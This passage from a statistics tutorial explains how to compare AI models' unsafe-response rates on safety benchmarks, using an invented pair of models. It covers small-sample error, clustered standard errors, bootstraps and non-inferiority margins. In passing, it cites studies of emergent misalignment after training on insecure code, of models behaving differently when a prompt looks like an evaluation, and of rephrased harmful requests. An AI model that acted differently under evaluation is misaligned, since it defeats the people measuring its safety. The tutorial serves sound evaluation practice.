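The confidence intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the distribution of an average of independent scores gets closer to a bell-shaped (normal) distribution as the number of scores grows, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. With few scores, the normal distribution can fit poorly, and the resulting error in a p-value or interval is called small-sample error. For a paired comparison of rare failures, the relevant sample size is closer to the 32 disagreements than to the 400 items.

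Suppose that A and B answer 100 items, B alone fails five, and A alone fails none. The normal interval for the difference runs from −9.3 to −0.7 points, which would make A significantly safer, but the exact p-value is 0.0625, the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way. The exact p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the models disagree on at least six items, and with exactly six, every disagreement must favor the same model. On a benchmark of 60 agent tasks, six disagreements amount to ten percentage points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) shows that a method that truly improved 5% of the tasks on such a benchmark and harmed none would reach significance only about 7.9% of the time.

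In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured small-sample error by simulation, where the true answer is known. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 datasets per experiment. They then calculated intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true value.

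For a single model and 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower with smaller datasets. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the normal method gives a standard error of zero. A model with no unsafe responses on a 100-item safety test would therefore get an interval from 0% to 0%.

When the unsafe rate is low, the ordinary interval also errs mostly in one direction. If a model's true rate is 6% and the developer tests 100 items, the interval misses the true rate 6.4% of the time. In almost nine out of ten of those misses, the whole interval is below 6%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

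For one model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is consistent with the data, using a standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. With no failures in 100 items, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. When two models have answered separate sets of questions, Fisher's exact test gives a similarly cautious interval for the ratio of their odds of success.

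Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models, A and B, with correlated results. In small samples, the normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their intended coverage, and only the Bayesian intervals came close. The Bayesian method begins with 10,000 candidate combinations of A's rate, B's rate and a correlation. It weights each candidate by how probable it makes the observed counts, then draws a new set of candidates in proportion to the weights. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences between A's and B's rates in the new set. The share of that set in which A is safer gives the probability that A is safer, which many people mistakenly think a p-value gives.

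That probability depends on the prior, the distribution from which the candidates come. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is a poor fit for models that already refuse most harmful requests. When they tested mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal method's. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, adds that their conclusion holds only if the analyst can specify an appropriate prior.

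Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can tell in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives take almost no extra effort and do no worse in large samples. They set no fixed cutoff. Miller recommended the normal method for evals with a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the simulations, the paired normal intervals had nearly the same coverage as the Bayesian ones when the two models had equal true rates, and the Bayesian advantage grew as the rates moved apart. A false positive is possible only when the rates are equal, so the normal method may be weaker at measuring large differences than at avoiding false positives.

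Arawjo later tested the Bayesian paired method against others and found that it performs worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because larger datasets rule out nearly all the candidates. With 400 items, only a handful of the 10,000 would carry most of the weight. Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the ordinary formula. For five disagreements to none, the interval becomes −9.9 to +0.1, which includes zero, in line with the exact test. For the developer's 400 items, it still runs from −5.8 to −0.2. Small-sample error therefore matters little for the invented example as a whole, but it would matter a lot for an analyst who looked only at the 100 items from long conversations.

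### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula for the standard error with repeated resampling of the data. For A and B it works as follows:

1. Make a list of 400 rows, one per item, each holding both models' results.
2. Draw 400 rows at random from the list, returning each row after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate A's unsafe rate minus B's in the new set.
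4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The bootstrap must resample whole rows, because resampling A's and B's results separately would break the pairing and bring the standard error back to 1.86 points. Resampling whole rows gives almost the same interval for the example as the paired formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The developer might use it for the ratio of A's unsafe rate to B's, to which the formula above does not apply.

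Resampling can only repeat outcomes already in the data, so in the case of five disagreements to none, no resampled set can contain an item that only A failed. The bootstrap interval runs from −10 to −1 points and wrongly excludes zero, as the normal interval does. If neither model failed any item, every resampled set would show a difference of zero and the interval would have no width.

In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no results, bootstrap intervals meant to have 95% coverage had 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100. Many of the simulated cases were deliberately extreme, with nearly all the disagreements in one direction. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, coverage was 83% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100. Arawjo still advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. When safety failures are rare, there is reason for caution even with more than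 100 items, because 100 items at the developer's rates would produce only about eight disagreements.

The bootstrap also retains any bias in how the developer chose the items, since every resampled set comes from the same list. It assumes that the rows are independent, and Miller points out that related questions violate this assumption just as they do for the central limit theorem. If A fails all four wordings of a scenario because of one weakness, resampling rows individually counts that weakness as four separate pieces of evidence.

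## What counts as one observation when items come in groups?

The paired interval for A and B, −5.8 to −0.2 points, assumes that the 400 items are independent observations, but they are 100 scenarios with four wordings each. A cluster is a group of items that have a common origin and whose results tend to agree. If the clustering here is moderate, an interval that accounts for it includes zero again.

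Safety items become related in several ways:

- The developer words one scenario several ways, as in the invented example.
- Translators put one item into several languages. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages.
- A writer fills one template with different details. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, tested agents on 300 pairs of situations that came from 43 families of templates.
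- A red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) combines one harmful request with several attack styles, such as role-play or encoded text.
- A grader scores successive turns of one conversation.

Turns in the same conversation are especially strongly linked, because each one builds on the model's earlier replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the model's last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed.

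### From a correlation to a design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

If the four wordings of a scenario always gave the same result, all the variance would lie between scenarios and ρ would be 1. It would be 0 if the results for two wordings of the same scenario were no more alike than those for wordings of different scenarios.

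The correlation determines how much precision the developer loses. Suppose that every cluster has m items, that each result has variance σ², and that any two results in a cluster have covariance ρσ². The sum of one cluster's results then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

variance of a cluster's sum = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Different clusters are independent, so their variances add. Adding them up and dividing by n², where n is the total number of items, gives the variance of the overall average:

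variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for n independent items. The second is the design effect, which is how much clustering multiplies that variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and adds that the average cluster size can reasonably replace m when clusters differ in size.

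The invented example has four wordings per scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5.

| | 400 independent items | 100 scenarios, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of independent items | 400 | 160 |
| Standard error | 1.41 points | 2.23 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −5.8 to −0.2 | −7.4 to +1.4 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The estimate is still −3 points, but the developer can no longer rule out that A is slightly less safe than B. Even weak clustering (any ρ above about 0.06) would have this effect, because the original interval only just excluded zero.

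Adding more wordings would hardly help. With ρ at 0.5, a scenario with four wordings is worth 1.6 independent items, one with twenty is worth 1.9, and the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. If the developer had instead written 400 different scenarios with one wording each, the standard error would have stayed at 1.41 points for the same number of responses. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models judged the same item ten times, the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark.

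### The correlation that matters in a comparison

For a comparison of two models, ρ must be the intraclass correlation of the paired differences, not of either model's own results. These correlations can differ greatly. Suppose the 14 items that both models failed are concentrated in four hard scenarios, while the 32 items on which they disagree come from 32 different scenarios. Each model's failures are then clustered, but the shared failures cancel when one model's results are subtracted from the other's. The paired differences therefore have a correlation of about zero, and the interval of −5.8 to −0.2 is still roughly right.

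*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, warns against applying the design effect for an overall rate to comparisons between models. Four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so for estimating an overall rate the 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Applying the same design effect to comparisons between models would adjust their precision in the wrong direction, because grouping by prompt makes these comparisons more precise when every model answers every prompt. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) avoids the problem by defining ρ as the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks.

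*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, draws its questions from written rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule (ρ) was between 0.87 and 0.91. This left about 130 independent observations out of several thousand questions and made the interval for one model's accuracy about six times wider. The paper concludes that three leading models within one point of each other can't be separated statistically. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from these correlations, which describe each model's own accuracy. If the three models fail on the same rules, a paired analysis could still separate them.

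### Clustered standard errors

The developer doesn't have to assume a value for ρ, because the clustered standard error takes the resemblance directly from the data. For paired differences, the formula that Miller gives is equivalent to:

clustered standard error = √( sum over clusters of [ sum of (dᵢ − d̄) within the cluster ]² ) / n

Here dᵢ is the paired difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference. The ordinary formula squares each item's deviation and then adds the squares, whereas the clustered formula adds the deviations within each scenario before squaring. Deviations with the same sign add up to a larger total, so agreement within scenarios raises the standard error. If the clusters are the same size, the developer can get practically the same answer by averaging the four differences in each scenario and treating the 100 averages as the data.

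The result depends on where the 32 disagreements fall. All three patterns below fit the table of results for A and B.

| Items that only B failed (22) | Items that only A failed (10) | Implied ρ | Clustered standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording in each of 22 scenarios | One wording in each of 10 scenarios | about 0 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| All four wordings of 3 scenarios, one wording of 10 others | All four wordings of 1 scenario, one wording of 6 others | 0.49 | 2.22 | 0.18 |
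| All four wordings of 5 scenarios, two wordings of 1 other | All four wordings of 2 scenarios, two wordings of 1 other | 0.92 | 2.72 | 0.27 |

McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.034 in every row, because it treats the 32 disagreements as 32 separate coin tosses.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The implied correlations in the last column are approximate, and come from squaring the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors to get the design effect, then using the average group size.

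| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics problems) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.09 |

These are capability tests from 2024, and the ratios describe one model's score instead of a difference between two models. That makes them a weak guide to how much clustering would matter in a safety comparison. But DROP and RACE-H both have several questions per passage, and clustering triples the standard error on one and barely changes it on the other, so an evaluator could not have guessed either ratio from the test's format.

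Clustering also makes a perfect result weaker evidence of safety. The formula cannot show this because it gives zero when no item fails. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would pass all 400 items 1.8% of the time if the items were independent. If each scenario's four wordings always passed or failed together, it would do so 37% of the time. Kaur advises against putting the equivalent number of independent items into the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the unsafe rate vary from cluster to cluster.

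### The cluster bootstrap

The only change to the bootstrap is that the developer draws 100 scenarios with replacement instead of 400 individual rows, keeping all four wordings and both models' results for each scenario drawn. The spread of the difference between the models over many such draws then accounts for the similarity of results within each scenario.

*MisleadQA* (2026), which tests models on misleading context, resamples its 489 groups of related items 10,000 times, using the same draws for every model so that the comparisons remain paired. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ran both kinds of bootstrap on 1,200 pairs of research proposals in 200 groups of six. Drawing whole groups widened the intervals for four models by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 draws. Clustering is most likely to change a conclusion when the evidence is already close to the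 threshold, as it is for A and B.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf uses the prompt cluster rather than the individual response as the unit of inference, because responses to the same prompt are correlated. One comparison, between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material, therefore has a sample size of 75 prompt clusters.

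In another of Nadaf's experiments, 27.7% of 2,100 responses were misaligned, with an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the responses were independent, the interval would run from about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. The responses came from three training runs, and differences among the runs may account for some of the extra width.

### Average wording or worst wording?

So far, we have used different wordings only as repeated measurements of a scenario. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) study the effect of wording itself. They took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and presented each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every form,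 and an AI grader from a different company marked the responses.

No single form was the most dangerous for all five models. Of 20 McNemar tests comparing a reworded form with the original, six were significant after correction for multiple testing, and in most of those the reworded form got fewer unsafe responses. But different requests failed in different forms. For each model, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of requests that got an unsafe response in at least one form, which they call the union. This share was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the model's worst single form. Bootstrap intervals for this gap, computed by resampling whole requests, excluded zero for all five models.

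The results for a request's five forms were also clearly correlated, but not perfectly. The union would equal the rate for a single form if all five always gave the same result, and would be 26% to 58% if they were independent. The observed values were 12% to 28%. Random variation between tries is unlikely to explain the differences between forms, because when Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on two of the models, with the randomness setting at zero, no request changed from safe to unsafe. Some of the correlation may come from the method, since the same translation software produced three of the four reworded forms.

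Using the union instead of the average can reverse a comparison. On the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to 14.9% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 18.9%. On the union, Gemini was worse, at 27.8% against 25.1%, though that gap is only ten requests and could be due to chance. The same reversal is possible for A and B. A's 24 failures are spread over 19 scenarios, while B's 36 failures could be all four wordings of 9 scenarios. A would then have the lower unsafe rate, 6% against 9%, but would fail at least one wording of 19% of the scenarios, against 9% for B.

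The average is the better estimand for users who ask once in whatever words occur to them. The union is better for modeling an attacker who keeps rephrasing, though its value depends on how many forms the evaluator tries. Zhou and colleagues stress that their five forms are not a sample from any defined population of wordings, so their intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of requests but not from the choice of forms.

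### When should standard errors allow for clustering?

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to cluster standard errors. They say clustering is needed when the researcher sampled whole clusters and left others out, or when whole clusters received the same treatment. If a researcher draws individual people at random from a country, for example, their incomes will be correlated within regions, but the ordinary standard error of average income is still correct.

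In an earlier version of the paper, from 2017, Abadie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly drew 1% of the units at random, and each sample included units from every cluster. Intervals based on the ordinary standard error, 0.007, contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, about seven times larger, and its intervals contained the true effect every time, so they were much wider than necessary.

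Both standard errors were correct, but for different estimands. The clustered one measures uncertainty about a population with many more clusters than the 100 in the sample. It would have been the right one to use if the researchers had drawn those 100 clusters from a population of 1,000. The sample would look the same in either case, so researchers can't tell from the data whether the sampling was clustered and have to know how the sample was drawn.

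The treatment here is the model, and every item is given to both A and B, so only the sampling matters. The 100 scenarios are a sample from many possible ones, so the standard error should allow for clustering by scenario. Assignment would matter if the developer sent half its users to A and half to B, because all of one user's conversations would go to the same model.

Clustering by hazard category makes the confidence interval too wide when the list of categories is fixed. Suppose the developer's policy names ten categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and the 100 scenarios include ten for each. Another study under the same policy would use the same ten categories, so chance plays no part in which categories appear. B may do much worse than A on fraud and slightly better on weapons, but that variation adds no sampling error to the average over the ten. The developer should still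 cluster by scenario within each category. If the developer instead claimed that A is safer for hazards in general, including ones the policy does not name, the ten categories would be a small sample of clusters, and probably not a random one.

When a study includes a large share of all the clusters in the population, the usual clustered standard error is too large, and Abadie and colleagues propose corrected versions. In census data on education and earnings that covered every US state, the ordinary standard error was 0.0012, the clustered one was 0.0269, and the corrected one was 0.0035. A developer could use such a correction only if it knew how many scenarios the population contained.

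The econometricians Cameron and Miller (not the Miller who wrote about evals) described a consensus in favour of larger clusters, up to the point where there are too few of them. Abadie and colleagues quote them and reply that this can make intervals unnecessarily wide, which also does harm. In AI safety, clustering too little is probably the more common error. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models and found that none described the dependence between items well enough for a reader to interpret a harm rate.

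### Groups within groups, and groups that cross

Groups are nested when each smaller group belongs to a single larger one. For example, several responses may belong to one wording, several wordings to one scenario, and several scenarios to one template. The usual rule is to cluster at the highest level at which the evaluator sampled. Clustering by scenario also accounts for any correlation between responses to the same wording, so the evaluator does not need a separate adjustment for each level.

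Researchers may disagree about which level of grouping to treat as one observation. Chen and colleagues used the matched pair of situations as their main unit, with repeated responses nested inside it. But pairs from one template may fail for the same reason, so they also ran cluster bootstraps over the 43 template families and over 51 finer groups, and repeated the analysis with each family left out in turn. A conclusion is safer if it holds at every plausible level.

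Whether prompts or responses are counted also affects what the rate means. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 harmful prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to at least one such response in five. But users receive single responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the report does not give the number of responses that were worse than a standard refusal.

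Groups cross when each item belongs to two groups and neither contains the other. If a developer combined 50 harmful requests with 8 attack styles, each of the 400 items would share its request with 7 others and its attack style with 49 others. Two-way clustering handles both:

two-way variance = variance clustered by request + variance clustered by attack style − variance with no clustering

The subtraction is needed because the first two terms both include each item's own variance. The calculation makes sense if the requests and the attack styles are both samples from larger sets. If the developer cares only about those 8 styles, it should cluster by request alone. Clark put the same choice to psychologists about participants and words.

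A bootstrap that accounts for nested groups doesn't necessarily account for crossed ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) draws 53 top-level groups and then draws cases within each, although the groups share the same cases. The paper acknowledges that this method accounts for the main source of dependence but is not a full two-way resampling.

### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and it is reliable only with a reasonable number of clusters. With few clusters, it tends to be too small, because the formula measures deviations from an average calculated from those same clusters. It is also unstable, because one unusual cluster can dominate the sum. In part of Nadaf's experiment, each version of the model gave 400 responses, as many as A or B did, but to only 8 questions.

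There is no exact minimum number of clusters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites a common recommendation to apply a correction below 30. The developer's 100 scenarios are well above that threshold, but the 25 long conversations fall below it. The simplest correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The multiplier is 2.06 for 25 clusters and 2.36 for 8.

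A more thorough remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap. It creates artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. For a paired comparison it works as follows:

1. Calculate the average difference and divide it by its clustered standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each scenario. On tails, reverse the sign of all its paired differences, as if A and B had swapped results.
3. Calculate the same ratio for the new dataset.
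4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial ratios at least as far from zero as the real one.

The study of gender patterns had 22 clusters, and this method raised its p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion. Nadaf uses a similar method, the sign-flip test, which also reverses the signs of whole clusters but compares the average differences themselves. For the middle pattern in the table for A and B, an exact sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.23, compared with 0.18 from the normal approximation. Only 20 of the 100 scenarios in that pattern contain a disagreement, and reversing the signs of the other 80 has no effect. If only five scenarios contained a disagreement, the p-value could not fall below 0.0625, however many wordings each scenario had.

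These methods can also fail. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on mathematics problems, could not get a usable wild cluster bootstrap for some yes-or-no outcomes and relied on a randomization test instead. An ordinary cluster bootstrap may be too strict. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of AI oversight of agents' actions, shuffled its data to remove any real effect and counted how often each method still found one at the 5% level. With 31 test cases from 17 tasks, the false positive rate was 5.4% to 6.8% when resampling individual cases and 2.4% to 4.6% when resampling whole tasks. In a second environment, resampling whole tasks gave a false positive rate of at most 0.6%, so it would have missed many real effects.

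Rare failures make the problem worse. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For harmful responses, the standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result and attributes the gap to a few bootstrap samples with almost no variation in harmful responses, which made the standard errors unstable. This is plausible, since the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples. But with only 20 clusters, the standard formula may also give p-values that are too small, so the evidence is weaker than 0.025 suggests.

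## Which null hypothesis should be tested?

Once the analysis allows for clustering, A's unsafe rate minus B's is −3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.23. The p-value for "no difference" is 0.18, so the developer can't claim that the models differ in safety. But if it wants to replace B because A is faster or more capable, it only has to show that A is not less safe.

A small, noisy test will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis, so choosing the null also determines who has the burden of proof. If the null is that models A and B are equally safe, such a test can make A look as safe as B, but if the null is that A is less safe, the same test leaves it unproven that A is as safe as B.

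### Four hypotheses for four decisions

Let D be A's unsafe rate minus B's in the item population, so a negative D means A is safer. Let m be the margin, the smallest increase in the unsafe rate that the developer would consider unacceptable.

| Decision | Null hypothesis | Reject the null when | Error that harms users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the models differ? (no difference) | D = 0 | the interval excludes 0 | missing a real increase |
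| Can we call A safer? (superiority) | D ≥ 0 | the upper bound is below 0 | announcing an improvement that isn't real |
| Can A replace B? (non-inferiority) | D ≥ m | the upper bound is below m | accepting a model that is worse by m or more |
| Are A and B interchangeable? (equivalence) | D ≤ −m or D ≥ m | the whole interval is between −m and m | treating a clearly worse model as the same |

The significance level limits the chance of a false positive, which is the harmful error in the last three rows, but not the chance of a false negative, which is the harmful error in the first row.

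The developer has not shown that A is safer, because the 95% interval for D extends to +1.4.

The non-inferiority result depends on the confidence level. The one-sided 95% upper bound is −3 + 1.645 × 2.226 = +0.66, where 2.226 is the standard error before rounding. This is below the 1-point margin, so A counts as no worse. The one-sided 97.5% upper bound is +1.4, which exceeds the margin, so A fails the test.

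Medical regulators use the stricter level. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the two-sided 95% interval to lie entirely on the acceptable side of the margin, which limits false positives to 2.5%. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the same rule. The FDA document excludes drug safety from its scope, but the European draft includes "non-inferior safety", meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

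Analysts usually test equivalence with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, both tests reject their null hypotheses when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For A and B that interval runs from −6.7 to +0.7, so the tests do not show that they are equivalent within 1 point. The interval extends past the margin only on the side where A is safer, which is no reason to keep A from users. Equivalence testing is better suited to a developer who claims that a technical change, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, left its behaviour the same.

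Two models' scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 points for the difference between a model's scores in the two languages. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all four models passed the equivalence test.

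### "No significant difference" is not "equally safe"

The FDA describes a trial of the anticoagulant ximelagatran against warfarin in patients at risk of stroke. The rate of strokes and similar events was 1.39 times as high on ximelagatran, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a doubling of the risk. The trial failed its non-inferiority test, which required an upper bound below 1.378.

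Two models can get identical scores on a sample even if their true rates differ by several points. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, tested language models on when to suspend actions whose justification had lapsed. Two of the models each agreed with the reference policy 45.2% of the time, but the interval for the difference ran from −4.3 to +4.3 percentage points.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates what happens when a developer confuses the two kinds of test. Suppose an update lowers a score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the update only if the data show harm beyond the tolerance releases it 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a non-inferiority rule.

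A rule that blocks A only if it is significantly worse than B becomes more lenient when the test has fewer scenarios. The next table compares this rule with one that requires non-inferiority with a margin of 1 point, assuming that A is really 3 points worse than B. Both rules use the stricter level. The standard error comes from the invented example, rescaled for the number of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Standard error | Released if not significantly worse | Released if non-inferior |
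|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.45 points | 90% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2.23 points | 73% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 1.11 points | 23% | under 0.01% |

Testing less helps a developer release A under the first rule, but makes it harder to release a good model under the non-inferiority rule. The non-inferiority rule is also demanding, because a model exactly as safe as B would pass only 7% of the time with 100 scenarios and 14% with 400. A developer who adopts it needs a much larger test or a model that is safer than B.

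*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which sets out methods for measuring how much AI helps people cause harm, argues that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends equivalence tests when a result is not significant. There is also little reason to presume that a new version is as safe as the old one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared new models in nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The paired 95% intervals for the two largest rises, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, excluded zero.

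Claims of equivalence are rarely supported by the right test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In Singh's experiment, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points if the true difference were zero. However, Singh's formula does not account for the requirement that both one-sided tests pass. With that requirement, 2,730 problems give about a 60% chance, and an 80% chance would require about 3,780.

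Some recent evaluations report nonsignificant results carefully. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found no significant loss of quality on questions outside a system's field, but one interval ran from −0.63 to +0.05 on a five-point scale, well past the paper's margin of 0.25. The paper therefore reports "no regression detected, equivalence not established".

Failing a non-inferiority test does not prove harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared two ways of running AI agents on 15 tasks, using a preset margin of 0.10 in reward. Four of six variants failed because their intervals were too wide, which the paper attributes to the small number of tasks. Two variants of the same configuration moved by 0.133 in opposite directions.

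### How large may the margin be?

A margin is the amount of extra harm the developer would accept, so the developer needs to justify it in terms of harm. If users send a million requests like those in the test each month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows almost 10,000 more unsafe responses. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the responses contain. The EMA said in an earlier guideline that no rule for setting a margin can cover every clinical situation.

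The developer must also fix the margin before seeing the results. Anyone who has seen A's upper bound of +1.4 can choose a margin of 1.5 and declare success. EMA strongly discourages margins set afterwards, and for the same reason rarely accepts a switch to non-inferiority after a superiority trial has failed. Testing for superiority after showing non-inferiority is less of a problem. FDA allows this in a trial with one main outcome, with no correction for the second test, while EMA wants both tests planned in advance.

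When no feasible trial could rule out a meaningful loss, EMA tells companies to say so instead of setting an "arbitrary achievable margin". *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image models, uses a rule that conflicts with this advice. The rule sets the margin to at least twice the standard error of the original model's score, so a noisier test gets a wider margin. For B's unsafe rate, the margin would be at least 2.9 points with 400 independent items and at least 5.7 points with 100.

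The other part of that rule comes from medicine and sets the margin at half of the comparison treatment's known benefit. This is meant to ensure that a new drug still beats a placebo. Suppose safety training lowered B's unsafe rate from 40% to 9%, a benefit of 31 percentage points. A could then have an unsafe rate of up to 24.5% and still preserve half of that benefit. The EMA warns against justifying a margin this way, because a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable.

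Borrowing a margin from another field is no better. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a study of a detector of AI-generated media, cites a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, which allowed 8 points, as context for its own margin. With an 8-point margin, the developer would accept an unsafe rate almost twice B's. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for 3 and 7. Reporting results for several margins lets readers apply their own, but the larger gap between the groups doesn't show that a difference of 5 points is harmless.

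The regulators disagree about whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has shown an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. EMA does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin at the planning stage, and weighs advantages separately once the trial has demonstrated them. EMA's approach seems better for AI models, because a new model is nearly always more capable in some way, and developers could routinely use that to justify a lenient safety margin.

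### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin becomes more lenient as failures become rarer. With B's unsafe rate at 9%, a margin of 1 percentage point allows A's rate to be about 1.1 times B's. If B's rate were 0.5%, the same margin would allow A's rate to be three times B's. A relative margin limits the ratio of the two rates instead. The FDA reports that in trials of heart drugs, where serious events are fairly rare, ratios have tended to stay more stable than differences when the background rate changes.

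Another weakness of absolute margins is that adding easy items can make a model pass. Suppose the developer adds 100 scenarios, again with four wordings each, that neither model ever fails. The difference shrinks from −3 to −1.5 points and the standard error from 2.23 to about 1.12. The 97.5% upper bound falls from +1.4 to +0.7, so A now passes with a margin of 1 point, although the developer has learned nothing new about where the models fail. The ratio of the two unsafe rates is still 24 to 36. If clustering affects the ratio as much as it affects the difference, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 1.21 both before and after the addition, so A would still fail with a relative margin of 11%.

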